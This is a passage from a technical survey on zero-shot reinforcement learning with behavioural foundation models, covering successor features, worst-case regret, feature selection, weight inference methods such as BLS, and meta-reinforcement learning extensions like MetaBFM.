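Researchers call this problem zero-shot reinforcement learning, and the resulting networks are the behavioural foundation models from the first section. *Proto Successor Measure* (2024), one of many variants, learns a single basis for the successor measures of all policies.

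### Data and weights that training misses

Approximation error is often worst for actions that are missing from the data. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that forward-backward networks overestimate the value of such actions, and more so when the dataset is small or lacks variety. On a maze task with a maximum return of 1,000, the predicted values rose as the data got worse, although the resulting policies earned little. He also removed every leftward move from the data and asked the agent to reach two goals. The standard network failed to reach either goal, but a version that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data reached both.

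The distribution of z in step 2 is another source of failure. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers commonly draw z from the feature vectors of recently visited states. This suits tasks of reaching a particular state, but it can neglect other rewards. If we treat the totals of the six routes as feature vectors, every z drawn this way is non-negative, so the network never trains on a task for which F is the best route.

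When some rewards were available during training, Grigsby and colleagues instead inferred the weights that fit those rewards and used them as z. They also trained the features directly to predict the rewards. The features became more predictive, but the effect on the policies was mixed.

### Average performance and worst-case loss

With continuous actions, a second network usually chooses the action, because the agent cannot compare infinitely many. This policy network trains to maximize

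E[z·ψ(s, π(s, z), z)],

where the average is over states from the data and weights z from a chosen distribution p(z). Borsa and colleagues state the same aim for transfer in general, which is to perform as well as possible under a distribution of tasks.

If the network could represent every policy exactly, maximizing the average would make the policy optimal for almost every sampled z, and p(z) would hardly matter. A real network has limited capacity and training time, so training raises the average most by improving the policies for common weights. Suppose w₁ is above 5/7 in only 1% of samples from p(z), spread evenly over that range, and the network never learns route A. It takes route B there instead, with a regret of 7w₁ − 5, which averages 1 and reaches 2 at w₁ = 1. The overall average falls by only 0.01, but the largest regret is 2.

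Drawing weights uniformly from all directions favours none of them, but each direction gets less training as the number of features grows. With two features, a third of all directions lie within 60 degrees of any given one, compared with only about one in 10,000 with 50 features.

Optimistic linear support looks for the weights where the loss could be largest and can give an upper limit on that loss. A network trained on sampled weights has no such limit, even if it performs well on average. One could also train it on the weights where it currently does worst, but finding those weights requires an estimate of the optimal value for each candidate.

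No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have measured the largest loss over all w for these networks. Published tests use a fixed list of tasks or a small random sample of weights. The closest evidence is from 2023, when Alegre and colleagues measured the largest regret of a network trained on random weights, but only in small environments with known coverage sets.

The worst-case loss would not always be difficult to measure. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) trained a network with nine features on a 9 × 9 grid and noted that its policies were satisfactory on most tasks but not perfect. With only 81 states, one could compute the optimal value for thousands of weight vectors and report the network's largest loss among them, which would be a lower limit on the worst case. For an upper limit, one could run the network's policies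 for a sample of weights, treat them as a stored set and solve the task exactly at each corner weight. This would take too long with 50 features, because the number of corner weights grows so quickly with the number of features.

### Choosing features for rewards outside the span

Adding features brings more rewards into the span but also enlarges the family the network has to cover. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asked which d features give the highest average return on rewards that need not lie in their span. He considered three kinds of random reward: an independent random value for every state and action, a single goal in a random place, and a random number of scattered rewards with random sizes and signs.

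He assumed that the agent receives a large penalty, with strength T, for departing from a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. The agent then does best by shifting slightly towards actions with a positive advantage under the reference policy. The gain in penalized return is proportional to the average squared advantage minus the squared error in the agent's estimate of the advantage. Good features are therefore rewards that produce large advantages relative to their size. A constant reward is useless as a feature because it gives no action an advantage.

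The best features are the same for all three kinds of reward. If the environment is deterministic and γ is close to 1, they describe how the reward varies over long distances. When γ is close to 0, they describe differences between the immediate rewards of actions in the same state. They are similar, but not identical, to the features of the forward-backward method and to the eigenfunctions of the Laplacian, an older choice based on how the reference policy moves between states. This similarity may explain why those two methods did best on average in an earlier comparison.

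Ollivier also showed that we cannot compare features by the squared error that the estimated values leave in their defining equation. For independent random rewards and random goals, the average of this error is the number of state-action pairs minus d for any d independent features. With 20 states, four actions and ten features, it is always 70. The error equals the part of the reward that the features cannot represent, and for random rewards this part has the same average size for any ten independent features.

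The optimality results hold to within an error that shrinks like 1/T², and Ollivier does not know how well they carry over to weaker penalties. He gives no algorithm for learning the features. The criterion is again an average. If d is smaller than the number of state-action pairs, some non-zero reward is always uncorrelated with every feature. For that reward, the agent infers z = 0 and receives no information about the task.

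### Inferring the weights from labelled states

Even with a perfect network, the agent has to turn a reward into a weight vector z. It usually does this by least squares, choosing the z that minimizes the average squared difference between z·φ(s) and r(s) over a sample of states with known rewards. The fit is exact for rewards in the span of the features φ. For other rewards, common states dominate the fit, so it can be poor at the few states where the reward is highest.

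The effect of a poor fit follows from the argument behind the nearest-point bound. Let r̂ be the fitted reward, and let the agent follow a policy that is optimal for r̂. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* proves that its loss on r is at most

‖M̂ − M*‖₁ · max |r̂(s) − r(s)|,

where M̂ and M* are the successor measures of the agent's policy and of the optimal one, and the first factor adds up the differences in discounted visits. That factor is at most 2/(1 − γ), which gives the earlier bound for two rewards that differ slightly on every step. The new form also shows that a bad fit costs nothing if the agent visits the same states as the optimal policy.

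The agent doesn't know M*, so the proposed method, BLS, relies on the observations that optimal policies tend to visit high-reward states and that rewards that rank states in the same order tend to lead to similar behaviour. BLS splits the sample into high-reward and low-reward states. Starting from the least-squares weights, it takes 500 gradient steps that raise the fitted reward in the first group and lower it in the second, with a penalty for moving far from the least-squares fit. This takes under 1.5 seconds on one graphics card.

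The second observation has clear exceptions. Suppose that with γ = 0.9 an agent can either stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per step, or walk for five steps without reward to a place that gives 1 per step from then on. Staying has a discounted return of 5 and walking has one of 5.9, so walking is better. If the reward for staying is 0.8 instead, staying has a return of 8 and is better, although the farther place still has the higher reward per step.

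On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, BLS raised the average success rate for all five feature-learning methods tested. The rate rose from 40.8% to 44.8% with forward-backward features, and the largest gain was from 32.6% to 45.3%. Averaged across the five sets of features, two methods that adjust the weights during 20 practice episodes reached 20.8% and 27.7%, compared with 28.7% for least squares and 35.1% for BLS. BLS also improved performance on 18 of 20 simulated movement tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks, although these gains were generally smaller.

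The averages hide large differences between tasks. With forward-backward features, BLS succeeded 88.8% of the time on one maze and 3.1% on a task with two cubes. On another maze it did worse than least squares, at 45.7% against 51.5%. The tasks differ in environment and data, so the inferred weights may not be the cause of these failures.

In one maze, the researchers also varied the number of features while keeping the number of labelled states fixed:

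| Features | Success with least squares | Success with BLS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70.9% | 84.7% |
| 50 | 74.3% | 87.7% |
| 100 | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| 200 | 25.3% | 82.1% |
| 500 | 9.2% | 79.6% |
| 1,000 | 22.0% | 82.7% |

A larger span did not help least squares and eventually made it nearly useless. BLS still worked with the same features, so much of the drop in performance came from the inferred weights rather than the policies. All these figures are averages over three seeds. The penalty works best when it is weak for sparse rewards and strong for dense ones.

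### Finding the weights by acting

Sometimes nobody can label a sample of states with rewards in advance, for instance when the reward is a user's reaction. Bagot and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, here weight vectors, while learning how good they are. At each step, the agent picks a vector z, takes one action from the network's policy for z and observes the reward.

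It estimates the true weights from the rewards so far by least squares, with a small penalty on long weight vectors. Let ẑ be this estimate and let V be the sum of φφᵀ over the visited states, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The agent then chooses the z that maximizes

ψ(s, z)·ẑ + √β · √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z)).

The first term is the estimated value of the policy for z. The second is large if that policy would encounter features the agent has rarely seen, much like the measure Qiao and Wang used for exploration. If each feature marks one region of the grid, V counts the visits to each region, so the second term sends the agent to neglected regions.

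On their 9 × 9 grid, Bagot and colleagues tested ten random weight vectors and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the rewards. The agent followed the optimal policy after about 100 to 150 steps, not many more than the 81 labels needed to record every state once. However, they had tuned β to stay at 1 for the first 50 steps and then fall to zero by step 150, so the time to convergence partly reflects this schedule. Maximizing the formula by gradient ascent was unstable, probably because of errors in ψ, so they compared random samples of z instead.

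The paper bounds the total regret by a sum of the exploration terms and leaves for future work a bound that depends only on the number of steps. It measures regret against the network's own policy for the true weights, so the regret does not include any gap between that policy and an optimal one. If the true reward lies outside the span of the features, the method fails however long the agent explores.

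### Changing the environment as well as the reward

The weight vector describes the reward but not the environment, so one network can cover many rewards only if the environment stays the same. Grigsby and colleagues tested this on a grid whose cells they could rearrange, with a different reward for each cell. Networks trained on one arrangement adapted to new rewards, but networks trained on several arrangements failed even on those arrangements. An agent that can't tell which arrangement it is in learns a compromise between them.

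Their remedy comes from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few episodes of experience. A second network uses the agent's recent history to summarize how the environment responds, and the policy treats this summary as part of the state. They tested it on a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded human movements while wind and gravity varied. The table gives the humanoid's joint position error (lower is better).

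| Training | Conditions seen in training | Conditions outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed environment | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied, with the summary | 121.5 | 145.9 |

The network in the first row is a special case because it trained without the variations. The summary recovers about 70% of the accuracy lost by training on varied conditions, but it helps much less outside the training range.

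Their full method, MetaBFM, also uses any rewards available during training. It learns a separate value estimate for these rewards and for exploration, and a setting at test time determines how much the policy relies on this estimate versus the successor features. They trained it on 10,000 body variations of a simulated two-legged walker, with only the reward for walking forwards. When the policy relied on the training reward, it matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning at walking. When it used successor features and inferred weights, it was noticeably worse at walking but could learn to walk backwards, crouch and walk while crouching, which the ordinary method could not. It also kept improving long after the two episodes per task used in training.

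On a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, MetaBFM matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on the 45 training tasks but failed on the five held-out tasks in every setting. Grigsby and colleagues then gave the agent a simpler new reward in all 50 environments, for moving the arm to a hidden target it had reached while exploring. With inferred weights, its success rate kept rising well past the two-episode training horizon, but it stayed close to chance with the other settings.
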